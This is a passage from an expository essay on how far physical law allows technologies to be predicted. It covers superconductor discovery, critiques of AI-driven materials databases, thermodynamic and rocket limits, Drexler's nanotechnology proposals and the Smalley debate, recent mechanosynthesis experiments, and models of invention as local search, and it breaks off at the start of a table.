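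Superconductivity also supports Anderson's objection. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury loses all its electrical resistance about four degrees above absolute zero. The Schrödinger equation, published in 1926, covers the electrons in mercury, but physicists didn't explain the effect until 1957. That year John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer showed that vibrations of a crystal can draw its electrons into pairs, which then move together without resistance. Before that, a bigger computer would have been little help, because physicists didn't know what to calculate. The objection is weaker once someone has found the right concept, as later discoveries of superconductors show.

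### Superconductors found by experiment and by calculation

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zürich, found signs of superconductivity at about 30 kelvin (−243 °C) in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper. The previous record, 23 kelvin, had stood since 1973, and many theorists doubted that pairing by vibrations could go much higher. Theory had not predicted this compound. Müller had a hunch that certain distortions of the crystal might strengthen the pairing in oxides. He and Bednorz had already tried many other oxides when Bednorz read a report by French chemists who had made this one without discovering that it superconducts. Within a year other researchers had a related compound that worked at 93 kelvin, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can reach. Physicists call this family the cuprates, after the copper.

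Computation did badly with the cuprates because their electrons repel one another strongly. The standard approximations to F implied that the parent compound, lanthanum copper oxide, would conduct like a metal, but it is an insulator. Forty years later, physicists still don't agree on what makes the electrons pair. For this reason, many study the Hubbard model, which Schuch and Verstraete describe as the minimal model thought to capture high-temperature superconductivity. Their hardness proof doesn't explain the failure, though, because it relies on magnetic fields that vary from point to point, which the cuprates don't have.

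For hydrogen-rich superconductors, calculation came before experiment. In 1968 Neil Ashcroft of Cornell University reasoned from the 1957 theory that metallic hydrogen should superconduct at high temperatures, because its atoms are the lightest and so vibrate fastest. Making metallic hydrogen takes extreme pressure, so in 2004 he suggested hydrogen-rich compounds instead. By then, programs could search for new crystal structures by generating arrangements of atoms, calculating their energies and modifying the best ones. These programs automated the kind of guessing and testing Miller describes.

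In 2014 Li and colleagues calculated that hydrogen sulphide, the gas that smells of rotten eggs, would superconduct at about 80 kelvin under 160 gigapascals, or 1.6 million times atmospheric pressure. Later that year Duan and colleagues considered a compound with more hydrogen, H₃S, and predicted 191 to 204 kelvin at 200 gigapascals. Their figures follow from a standard formula for the temperature T below which a material superconducts:

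T = (ω/1.2) × exp[−1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ(1 + 0.62λ))].

Here ω is an average frequency of the crystal's vibrations, expressed as a temperature; λ measures how strongly the vibrations attract electrons to one another; and μ measures how much of the electrons' repulsion remains. Duan and colleagues calculated that ω was about 1,335 kelvin and λ was 2.19. They used customary values for μ instead of calculating it. The formula gives 204 kelvin with μ at 0.10 and 191 kelvin with μ at 0.13.

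Mikhail Eremets and his colleagues in Mainz had started compressing hydrogen sulphide because of the 80-kelvin prediction. They reported superconductivity at 190 kelvin in December 2014 and at 203 kelvin (−70 °C) the following year, under about 155 gigapascals. The hydrogen sulphide had evidently broken down under pressure and formed H₃S.

The prediction for lanthanum hydride, LaH₁₀, came further ahead of experiment. In 2017 Liu and colleagues, including Ashcroft, predicted that it would superconduct at 274 to 286 kelvin under 210 gigapascals. Two teams announced measurements in 2018 and published them in 2019. One found about 260 kelvin at 180 to 200 gigapascals, and the other 250 kelvin at about 170. The prediction was between 5 and 15 per cent too high, which is impressive for a compound that nobody had made when work on it began. Neither LaH₁₀ nor H₃S has a practical use so far, because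 each superconducts only as a speck squeezed between two diamonds.

The hydrides were easier than the cuprates because physicists already understood how their electrons pair, and because the usual approximations to F work well for them. Their repeating units are also small, with four atoms in H₃S and eleven in LaH₁₀. Ashcroft had also already proposed looking at hydrides, and magnesium diboride shows how much that guidance mattered. Chemists had known of this compound since the 1950s, and its electrons also pair through vibrations. Theorists could probably have calculated in the 1990s that it superconducts, but they did so only after Jun Akimitsu's group in Japan discovered it experimentally in 2001, at 39 kelvin. The calculations followed within months.

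### Searching for every stable compound

More recently, researchers have used databases of DFT energies to search for stable compounds of almost every kind, without a hint like Ashcroft's. A compound is predicted to be stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The lowest energies across all possible compositions form a surface called the convex hull, and a candidate's distance from it is the usual measure of its stability.

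In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a machine-learning system that proposes crystal structures, predicts their energies and uses DFT calculations to check the promising ones. It produced 2.2 million structures below the existing hull, and DeepMind considered about 380,000 of them stable. DeepMind said that other laboratories had independently made 736 of its structures. On the same day a team in Berkeley described the A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and identify the products with X-rays. The team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

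Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, looked through the lists from DeepMind's GNoME and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. By their count, 41,667 of the 384,870 supposedly stable entries, about 11 per cent, contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. They also picked ten entries at random and matched all ten to structures in the main database of known inorganic crystals. DeepMind told a reporter that it stood by all its claims, according to Silicon Republic.

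Many of the entries also place very similar atoms, such as terbium and samarium, on separate sites in a regular pattern. In a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random. The calculations leave out this mixing because they assume a temperature of absolute zero. When equal numbers of two kinds of atom mix at random over a set of sites, the free energy falls by kT ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 °C that is about 76 millielectronvolts. A regular pattern is stable only if it lowers the energy by more than this, which it doesn't do for two nearly identical metals.

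The same mistake affected the A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues re-examined its X-ray data and concluded that it had made nothing new (recounted in Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*). About two thirds of the products were probably known compounds with mixed atoms, and chemists had already reported most of the others. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues then explained in *Author Correction* that the A-Lab's compounds were new to its prediction platform but not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had mistakenly been in the training data and four that X-rays could not identify conclusively, leaving 36 successes from 57 targets.

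Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida ran a stricter test. They took 34 compounds that three public databases list as stable or nearly stable, and tried to make them by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. Eight formed a predicted structure or a close competitor with the same composition. Three of the eight were already known, and two others had close precedents. The remaining three, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were completely new. Of the 26 failures, eleven separated into other compounds. In another ten, atoms that were predicted to be separate were mixed, although X-rays could not rule out the predicted order in three of these. Some of the 26 might still form by a slower method than arc melting.

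The three databases also give conflicting results, even though all of them rely on DFT. Of the 34 targets, 31 appear in more than one database, and 14 of those are listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

Success rates have differed enormously between experiments. The table uses figures that Di Gianluca and colleagues collected, together with their own.

| Test | Targets attempted | Formed, by the team's count | New to science |
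|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues, one chemical family | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues, sulphides and selenides | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 | 0, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues, database targets | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Florida arc-melting test | 34 | 8 | 3 |

Gautier and colleagues had the best result by far, in 2015, well before GNoME. They considered only compounds of three elements with 18 outer electrons per formula unit, a family chemists already understood well, and chose targets that lay far below the hull. The Florida results show a similar pattern. Eleven of the 34 targets lay below the hull in one of the databases, had no vibrations that would make the structure collapse, and had less than a 20 per cent predicted chance of mixed atoms. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team noticed this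 after seeing the results, so the filter needs a test on new targets. In *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026), An, Zhu and colleagues screened 894 compounds classed as stable in earlier calculations, first by their energies and then by whether their structures would survive the atoms' vibrations. Only 166 passed both stages.

All these searches depend on a person or program first proposing the right structure. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, grew crystals of GdNiSn₄ and found a previously unreported type of structure, made of alternating layers of two known kinds. They then tested two leading generative models, MatterGen and DiffCSP++. Neither produced the right structure in the number of attempts allowed, even though DiffCSP++ had the crystal's symmetry and the types of site its atoms occupy. Once Zhang and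 colleagues had the structure, however, known laws were enough to check it, since ordinary DFT correctly gave it a lower energy than the arrangement chemists had previously assumed for this family.

Very few proposals have reached a demonstrated use. In 2025 Microsoft's MatterGen team used their model to propose a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. They made the compound, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169, which is close for a first attempt. But its tantalum and chromium atoms were mixed in the crystal, and Di Gianluca and colleagues note that chemists had made this form of the compound in 1971. In 2024 another Microsoft group, working with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, narrowed more than 32 million candidates to 18 and made a few that conduct ions and might serve in batteries. CRESt, a robotic system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closer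 to a working product in 2025. It tested more than 900 mixtures of elements and found a fuel-cell catalyst that gave about nine times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. CRESt learned from some 3,500 electrochemical tests, so its result owes more to measurement than to calculation from known laws.

Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that data are too scarce and synthesis too complicated for artificial intelligence to find new materials without deep chemical insight. Cheetham and Seshadri are more hopeful about long lists of candidates, provided that the entries are real compounds. They reviewed past breakthroughs and found that most came from exploring compounds chemists already had, as with the first cuprate superconductor and magnesium diboride.

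## What physics can establish in advance

A search for materials makes predictions about one compound at a time. Known physics also supports broader conclusions. It can set a limit that applies to every possible design, or show that a capability is feasible, which requires only one design that would work.

### Limits on every design

The French engineer Sadi Carnot found one of the earliest such limits in 1824, more than a century after steam engines came into use. A heat engine takes heat Q from something hot, turns part of it into work W and passes the remainder, Q − W, to something cold. A body that loses heat at absolute temperature T also loses entropy, a measure of disorder, equal to the heat divided by T. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the cold body must gain at least as much as the hot one loses:

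(Q − W)/T_cold ≥ Q/T_hot, and therefore W/Q ≤ 1 − T_cold/T_hot.

An engine that runs on steam at 600 °C (873 kelvin) and is cooled by a river at 20 °C (293 kelvin) can turn at most 66 per cent of the heat into work. Carnot, who concluded that such a limit exists, thought that heat was an indestructible fluid, and physicists worked out the derivation of this figure only after they had given up that idea. His conclusion still held after the theory changed, and it applies to gas turbines and other engines that he never saw.

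Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a similar limit for computers in 1961. A bit of memory can hold 0 or 1 before a computer erases it, but it always holds 0 afterwards. Halving the number of possible states lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, so erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that erased 10²⁰ bits every second would give off at least 0.29 watts. Present chips use thousands of times more energy for each operation than the minimum for erasing a bit.

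A forecaster can easily apply such a limit too widely. Carnot's limit applies to engines that run on heat, but not to fuel cells, which turn chemical energy directly into electricity. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and in 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation without erasing any, if it kept enough information to run each step backwards. Before treating a limit on a process as a limit on a capability, a forecaster has to check that every way of achieving the capability uses that process.

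A physicist cannot learn from a limit how close anyone will get to it, or with what design. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine that came near Carnot's limit on efficiency. He had to abandon the cycle he first planned, and the engine he demonstrated in 1897 turned about 26 per cent of its fuel's energy into work. It was far more efficient than the steam engines of the time, but nobody could have derived its design, which injected fuel into compressed air, from Carnot's formula.

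In *Drexler's Law*, published by Edge, Eric Drexler, the engineer who developed exploratory engineering, gives his first law as "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." Much like Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, this is a claim about what people do, and it doesn't follow from the physical limits. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, although physics would allow higher speeds, because most passengers prefer cheaper tickets to faster flights.

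### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, published a paper in 1903 arguing that rockets could carry people into space. A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backwards. If a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass dm at speed v_e relative to itself, conservation of momentum means that it gains speed v_e dm/m. Adding up these gains while the mass falls from m₀, with full tanks, to m₁, with empty ones, gives the rocket equation:

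Δv = v_e ln(m₀/m₁).

Here Δv is the total gain in speed. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second, and gravity and air resistance on the way up raise the required Δv to about 9.4.

Chemistry limits the exhaust speed v_e. Burning hydrogen in oxygen releases about 16 million joules per kilogram of water formed. If all that energy went into motion, the exhaust would leave at about 5.6 kilometres a second. Real engines reach about 4.4, since some of the energy stays in the exhaust as heat. The required mass ratio m₀/m₁ is then e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, so propellant makes up 88 per cent of the rocket's mass at take-off. Kerosene and oxygen give an exhaust speed of roughly 3.0, which raises the ratio to about 23 and the propellant's share to nearly 96 per cent.

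Whether such a rocket can be built depends on how light its tanks and engines are. If they weigh a tenth as much as the propellant, the kerosene rocket can't reach orbit, because they would weigh more than twice the roughly 4 per cent of take-off mass left for everything except propellant. Dividing the rocket into two stages solves this, because it can drop the first set of tanks and engines halfway, and each stage has to supply only 4.7 kilometres a second. The table gives the results for both fuels.

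| Exhaust speed (km/s) | Stages | Mass ratio of each stage | Payload as a share of take-off mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 1 | 8.5 | 3.0% |
| 4.4 | 2 | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| 3.0 | 1 | 23 | impossible |
| 3.0 | 2 | 4.8 | 1.7% |

Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper described a single rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen. He published his analysis of staged "rocket trains" in 1929, although a Fourmilab review of one of Drexler's books credits him with a multistage design by 1903. In both 1903 and 1929, he had good grounds for thinking that orbital flight was feasible. In a passage reproduced in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler says that engineers of the period could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures fairly accurately, although nobody yet had the skills to make them.

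Tsiolkovsky could not foresee much else about the rocket that first reached orbit. The Soviet R-7, which launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, burned kerosene instead of hydrogen. It had twenty main combustion chambers because its engineers had trouble getting large ones to burn steadily. It steered with gyroscopes and radio signals. The Soviet government had paid for it as a missile to carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States, a purpose Tsiolkovsky could not have guessed in 1903, 35 years before chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. He died in 1935, and he could not have calculated from his equation when a rocket would reach orbit.

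### Drexler's method

Drexler turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. LessWrong's *exploratory engineering* defines exploratory design as design that leads to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce, whereas ordinary design leads to a product. In *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo compares the method to theoretical computer science, which works out what computers can and can't do and leaves building them to others.

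The method has three rules. First, the engineer may use only laws and data that experiments have thoroughly confirmed. Szabo therefore excludes wormholes, because the physics behind them is too new, and long-range weather forecasting, because it would need a scientific breakthrough. Second, the engineer must leave wide margins for error. If she can calculate the strength of a part only to within a factor of two, she makes it four times as strong as necessary. A manufacturer could not afford this, since a competitor would sell something lighter and cheaper, but an exploratory design never has to compete. Third, she claims only that some design would work, not that it is a good one or that anyone will build it.

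If present knowledge correctly shows that a design would work, the design's performance is a lower bound on future capability. Later discoveries can add better designs, but they don't stop this one from working. A physical limit gives an upper bound, and together they can bracket the best that engineers will ever do. For example, a known engine that burns hydrogen and oxygen has an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres a second, and the energy of the reaction limits any such engine to 5.6.

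The bound can be far too low, because it leaves out everything that depends on undiscovered phenomena. An engineer in 1900 could have designed an orbital rocket, but not a nuclear reactor or a hospital scanner with superconducting magnets. An exploratory engineer therefore cannot say what the most important technologies of the next century will be. The abstract of Drexler's 2013 Oxford Martin School lecture, *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology*, claims only that the method answers a "limited yet illuminating range of questions".

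The bound can also be too high if the analysis omits something. Szabo is therefore too confident in writing that new discoveries would not invalidate these designs, because they rest on thoroughly demonstrated theories. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge understood mechanics, but their calculations left out the way wind could make the deck twist, and the bridge collapsed in 1940 without any law of physics having to change. The calculations behind GNoME's crystals had a similar gap, since they ignored the random mixing of similar atoms. Wide margins protect a design against errors in the effects its designer has considered, but they may not protect it against an effect she has overlooked.

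### *Nanosystems* and its critics

Drexler's most ambitious use of the method was *Nanosystems* (1992), a book based on his doctoral thesis at MIT. It describes desktop factories that would build large objects with every atom in its intended place. By 2013 Drexler was calling this atomically precise manufacturing. The basic process is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine brings reactive molecules together at a chosen point so that they bond only there. In ordinary chemistry, molecules meet by drifting through a liquid or gas.

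A mechanical arm whose tip travels ten centimetres at one metre a second takes a tenth of a second. An arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, takes a ten-millionth of a second to make the equivalent movement, so it can make a million times as many movements in the same time. Drexler infers that a factory of such arms could produce a million times as much for its weight.

The second calculation concerns heat, which makes small things shake. If an arm behaves like a spring of stiffness s, its tip typically moves by √(kT/s) in any one direction. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at 300 kelvin, that is about 0.02 nanometres, or an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms in diamond. A sufficiently stiff arm could therefore hit the right atom almost every time, though neither calculation shows how to make one.

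Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought molecular assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom, were impossible. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such a machine would need many fingers to control all the atoms around the reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit, and the atom they carried would stick to them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which the two men argue about this.

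Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. He argued that living cells show this is enough, since enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machinery) have no fingers either. Smalley then changed his objection. He wrote that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could never make steel or a silicon crystal, and a machine that worked without water would need an unknown chemistry. Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes and that positioning molecules could do much of what water and enzymes do in a cell. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the reactions a machine could perform reliably would make "a very, very short list".

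Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers and water. By the 1980s Alexander Klibanov and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had shown that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents, and factories grow silicon crystals from molten silicon without enzymes. In a 2004 letter reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. But Smalley's point about the list was serious. Drexler had general reasons to expect a long list, including the great variety of reactions chemists already use, but neither man had experiments to settle how many of those reactions a machine could carry out by position alone.

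A US National Academies committee reached a similar view in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (National Research Council, 2006). Congress had asked whether molecules could assemble themselves into useful materials and devices, and the committee decided to consider Drexler's larger proposal as well. It accepted that his arguments used established science and compared them to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper, but pointed out that showing a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It found that the best research path could not be predicted either, so it recommended funding experiments that tested parts of the theory.

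Drexler described this assessment as favourable in a 2013 opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School. It was favourable in that the committee found no physical law against his machines and wanted experiments, but the committee declined to endorse the performance claims in *Nanosystems*. A later review by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive.

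The comparison with Tsiolkovsky also makes Drexler's case look stronger than it was. Small rockets, metal tanks and liquid hydrogen, which James Dewar first produced in 1898, already existed in 1903, and Tsiolkovsky proposed combining them on a larger scale. When Drexler wrote in 1992, living cells were the only machines of any kind that built three-dimensional objects by bonding molecules at chosen points.

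In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) disputed Drexler's timetable. He thought little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, but that the book said almost nothing about how fast people would acquire the abilities it described. The physics was consistent with a few more centuries of growth at the present rate, or with millennia of growth at a tenth of that rate. Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since Drexler's first book on the subject, researchers had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way, leaving one to three centuries to go. At a constant pace, his figures give about 60 to 240 years. The estimate assumes researchers of roughly present ability, and an advanced agent might need less time.

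Hanson also objected to Drexler's expectation that the technology would transform the world suddenly once it was mature. Drexler reasoned that mature factories could make things very quickly, including more factories. Hanson replied that jet aircraft can circle the world in a day or so, but this never meant the first industrial nation could take over the world. The speed of a finished technology is poor evidence about how quickly people will develop it, especially if each intermediate stage has to yield products that people will buy. Szabo had raised the problem of finding buyers in 1994, when he described a "product desert" between existing industry and nanotechnology.

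Drexler did not claim to know the date. In the 2013 piece he wrote that the path would not be short and revolutionary results would not come quickly. Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions*, an account of his views from about the same time, says that how long it would take is unknown. He and Hanson therefore agreed that the date does not follow from physics, and disagreed mainly about how abrupt the final stages would be.

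### Building with single atoms in 2025 and 2026

No one has built a factory like those in *Nanosystems*, but CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has recently reported mechanosynthesis on a very small scale. Its researchers include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who have worked on Drexler's proposals for decades. They use a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. The company's preprint *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes the reverse arrangement, in which a flat piece of silicon moves over tall molecules standing on another surface. Each molecule acts first as the tip and then as a tool that reacts with the silicon. The first reaction they reported was the removal of single hydrogen atoms.

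In May 2026 the company reported adding carbon to a silicon surface. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a three-legged molecule as the tool. A germanium atom at the top of the molecule holds a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. The researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon's hydrogen coating where they want the carbon to go, then use a voltage to knock the iodine off the tool. With the voltage at zero, they bring the silicon towards the tool and back, going 0.05 nanometres closer on each attempt, until the carbon bonds to the silicon. As they pull the silicon away, the bond to germanium breaks and the carbon pair stays on the silicon.

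This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The researchers placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. In other experiments they added a second pair to one already in place, making a surface-bound four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. They did this in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, without water or enzymes, which is good evidence against Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs a liquid.

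The list of reliable reactions is still short, and the experiments show that it is hard to extend by calculation. When the researchers pull the tool away, either the germanium–carbon bond or the silicon–carbon bond could break. Calculations on small model molecules gave energies of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium–carbon bond and 5.139 for the silicon–carbon bond, which suggests that the silicon–carbon bond should break slightly more easily. In the experiments, the germanium–carbon bond usually broke instead. A fuller simulation of the whole process did match the experimental results.

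In another case, a simple calculation was a good guide. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the same tool, used on bare silicon, left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They reasoned that replacing the tool's germanium with carbon would strengthen its internal bond to about 5.49 electronvolts, and so favour removing silicon. They made the new tool, which also had shorter legs, and it removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin.

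Current experiments are still very far from what *Nanosystems* proposes. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 93 per cent, nine steps all succeed a little more than half the time, and a thousand almost never do. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, a machine could make only about one error in 1.4 million steps. Correcting mistakes would relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues did remove a stray silicon atom that one reaction had left behind. *Nanosystems* also proposes about a million operations a second in each device, whereas Cowie and colleagues stop to take an image after every 0.05-nanometre step. Both 2026 papers are preprints from a company that wants to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues declare patents and keep their data private. Independent groups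 therefore still need to repeat the work.

The company may not be on the fastest route. In 2003 Drexler suggested starting with molecules that assemble themselves in solution and using those to build better machines, possibly with the help of scanning probes. In his later essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he hopes for progress through proteins that AI systems help design, and stresses that atomically precise construction does not require picking up individual atoms.

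## How inventions are found by local search and recombination

The researchers who now place carbon atoms on silicon began with an existing microscope and reversed its usual arrangement. Most inventors also look for new designs by changing or combining ones they already know. The starting point matters in this kind of local search, because an inventor can usually find a design one step from her last one far more easily than an equally good design a hundred steps away.

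### Learning from one trial where to try next

Callander (2011), in *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error*, models a searcher who knows roughly how her choices affect the outcome but has to try each one to see its exact result. For example, a steelmaker might vary the amount of one ingredient in an alloy to find out how strong each version is. Callander assumes that a graph of outcomes against choices is a Brownian path, which is a random, jagged line. When the amount of the ingredient increases by d, the strength changes by μd on average. The variance of that change (the average squared distance from its expected value) is σ²d, and changes over separate ranges are independent. The steelmaker knows the drift μ and the variance per unit of the ingredient, σ², but not the path itself.

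Suppose she has tried several alloys. For one that contains d units more of the ingredient than the richest she has tried, her best guess is the last result plus μd, with a variance of σ²d. An alloy between two that she has tried is easier to predict, because the path has to pass through both results. If those two are L units apart and the new alloy is d units from the first, the first result alone would leave a variance of σ²d. The second result reduces this by (σ²d)²/(σ²L), which is the squared covariance of the two unknown strengths divided by the variance of the second. That leaves

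σ²d − σ²d²/L = σ²d(L − d)/L.

When two trials are L = 10 units apart, the variance between them is greatest at the midpoint, where it is 2.5σ². Five units beyond the last trial, it is twice that, 5σ². Even though the steelmaker knows the law that generated the path, she still has to melt metal to find out the result of a new trial.

Her early results also determine where she looks next. Callander's *Searching for Good Policies* (2008) uses the same kind of path for voters choosing policies, and the mathematics applies equally well to designs. The ideal outcome is zero, and the searchers want the smallest expected squared miss on the next trial alone. With μ = −1 and σ² = 4, the values in Callander's simulations, a known design that misses by 3 has a squared miss of 9. One unit further along, the expected miss is 2 and the variance is 4, so the expected squared miss is 2² + 4 = 8 and the trial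 is worth making. If the result is between 0 and 2, the searchers keep the new design. If it is above 3.25, which has a probability of about 27 per cent, they return to the old design and never experiment again. They know that a perfect design exists somewhere on the path, but reaching one better than the old design would now take a longer and riskier step.

Callander simulated 10,000 searches from each of ten starting points. Depending on the starting point, between 17 and 50 per cent got stuck at an unappealing outcome. More patient searchers would give up less often, but he notes that some would still get stuck if they discounted the future at all. This differs from lock-in, where the cost of switching keeps a design in use, because nothing in the model ties searchers to the old design.

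For a real alloy, the laws of physics fix every point on the graph, and a computer might calculate one without an experiment. The model still applies if each calculation takes effort and covers only one alloy, but not if the whole shape of the graph can be derived from theory at once. The model also assumes that the searcher knows μ and σ² exactly, which is optimistic, since in a new field she would have to estimate them from the same few trials.

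A long leap can still help the people who come later. In *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021), researchers choose which points on a Brownian path to investigate. A discovery brings the most immediate benefit at a moderate distance from existing knowledge. One much further out is of little use at first, but it makes every question in between easier to answer, so later researchers succeed more often. Firms may also leap to avoid competition, according to *Innovation on Rugged Technological Landscapes* by Callander, Lambert and Matouschek. They understand the opportunities inside an existing market better, but they face more direct competition there.

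### Landscapes with many peaks

Most designs have many parts, and changing one can spoil the others. A more powerful aeroplane engine is usually heavier and may need a larger wing, which adds drag. In the late 1980s Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed the NK model to study such interactions. A design has N parts, each of which comes in two versions, so there are 2ᴺ possible designs. Each part's contribution to performance depends on its own version and those of K other parts. A computer assigns a random contribution between 0 and 1 to every combination of those K + 1 versions, and the design's performance is the average of its parts' contributions. The designs form a landscape in which height is performance and neighbouring designs differ in one part.

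If K is 0, the best version of each part doesn't depend on the others, so an inventor can improve the parts one at a time and reach the single highest peak in at most N changes. If K is N − 1, changing any part gives every part a new random contribution, so a design's performance doesn't help predict its neighbours'. A design is a local peak if it is better than all N of its neighbours. Each of these N + 1 designs is equally likely to be the best, so a given design has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being a peak, and the expected number of peaks is 2ᴺ/(N + 1). With 20 parts, that is about 50,000 peaks among roughly a million designs. An inventor who changes one part at a time and keeps only improvements will stop at the first peak she reaches, which is very unlikely to be the highest.

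An inventor stuck on a local peak, where no change to a single part improves the design, could escape by changing several parts at once, but with 20 parts there are 190 ways to choose two to change and 1,140 ways to choose three. If each part has two versions, there are about a million possible designs, and a computer that tested one a second could get through them all in about twelve days. With 100 parts there would be about 10³⁰ designs, too many for any computer to test. The NK model uses random numbers for how well each design works, so nobody can use it to work out how many peaks there are for aeroplanes. It does show why a complete set of physical laws may be little help to someone improving a complicated machine one part at a time.

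### Building new things from old ones

Inventors can also escape a local peak by borrowing something that other people developed for another purpose. The economist W. Brian Arthur argues in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that all technologies are combinations of earlier ones, and that each new technology can become a component of others. In 2006, he and Wolfgang Polak tested this idea with a computer program that invented logic circuits. The program started with one simple component, wired copies together at random, and kept any circuit that met a need on a list. It could then use that circuit as a component.

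Arthur and Polak's program eventually built a circuit that added two eight-bit numbers. There are about 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ ways for the 9 outputs of such a circuit to depend on its 16 inputs, so random wiring alone would never have found it. Arthur and Polak found that the program could build complicated circuits only by first building simpler ones that were useful in themselves. But they had listed the needs beforehand, so the program did not face the problem Kauffman raises about uses that nobody can list.

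In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman considered how quickly possible combinations of ideas multiply. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 200 ideas give 19,900. If even a small, constant fraction of pairs produces a useful new idea, the stock of ideas eventually grows faster than any exponential. Weitzman concluded that long-run growth is limited by people's capacity to develop promising ideas, rather than by a shortage of ideas. A forecaster has a similar difficulty, because to predict inventions she would have to examine the pairs faster than all the inventors together.

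Reusing too many combinations as components can also reduce the number of inventions. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) illustrates this with three children who build toys from equal numbers of Lego pieces. One has only single bricks. A second has glued together pieces that often go together, such as wheels and axles, and makes the most toys. The third has also glued together pieces that only occasionally go together. She makes the fewest, because she often lacks the single bricks to finish a toy.

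Some inventions stay in Kauffman's adjacent possible, one step from what people already have, for a very long time. In the magazine Asterisk, the maker of a historical tree of more than 1,550 technologies gives the hourglass as an example. People have blown glass for about 2,000 years and used water clocks for at least 3,500, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks. A forecaster in ancient Rome could have listed the hourglass among the devices within reach and still misdated its arrival by more than a thousand years. The tree's maker does not think anyone can extrapolate from the tree to the next big technology.

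### How a component's usefulness changes

A more modest aim is to predict which components will matter. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, define a component's usefulness as the number of products someone could no longer make without it. They measured how usefulness changes as a person acquires other components, averaging over every possible order. The table gives their data and how often one component overtook another in usefulness.

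| Field | Products | Components | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79,258 words | 26 letters | few |
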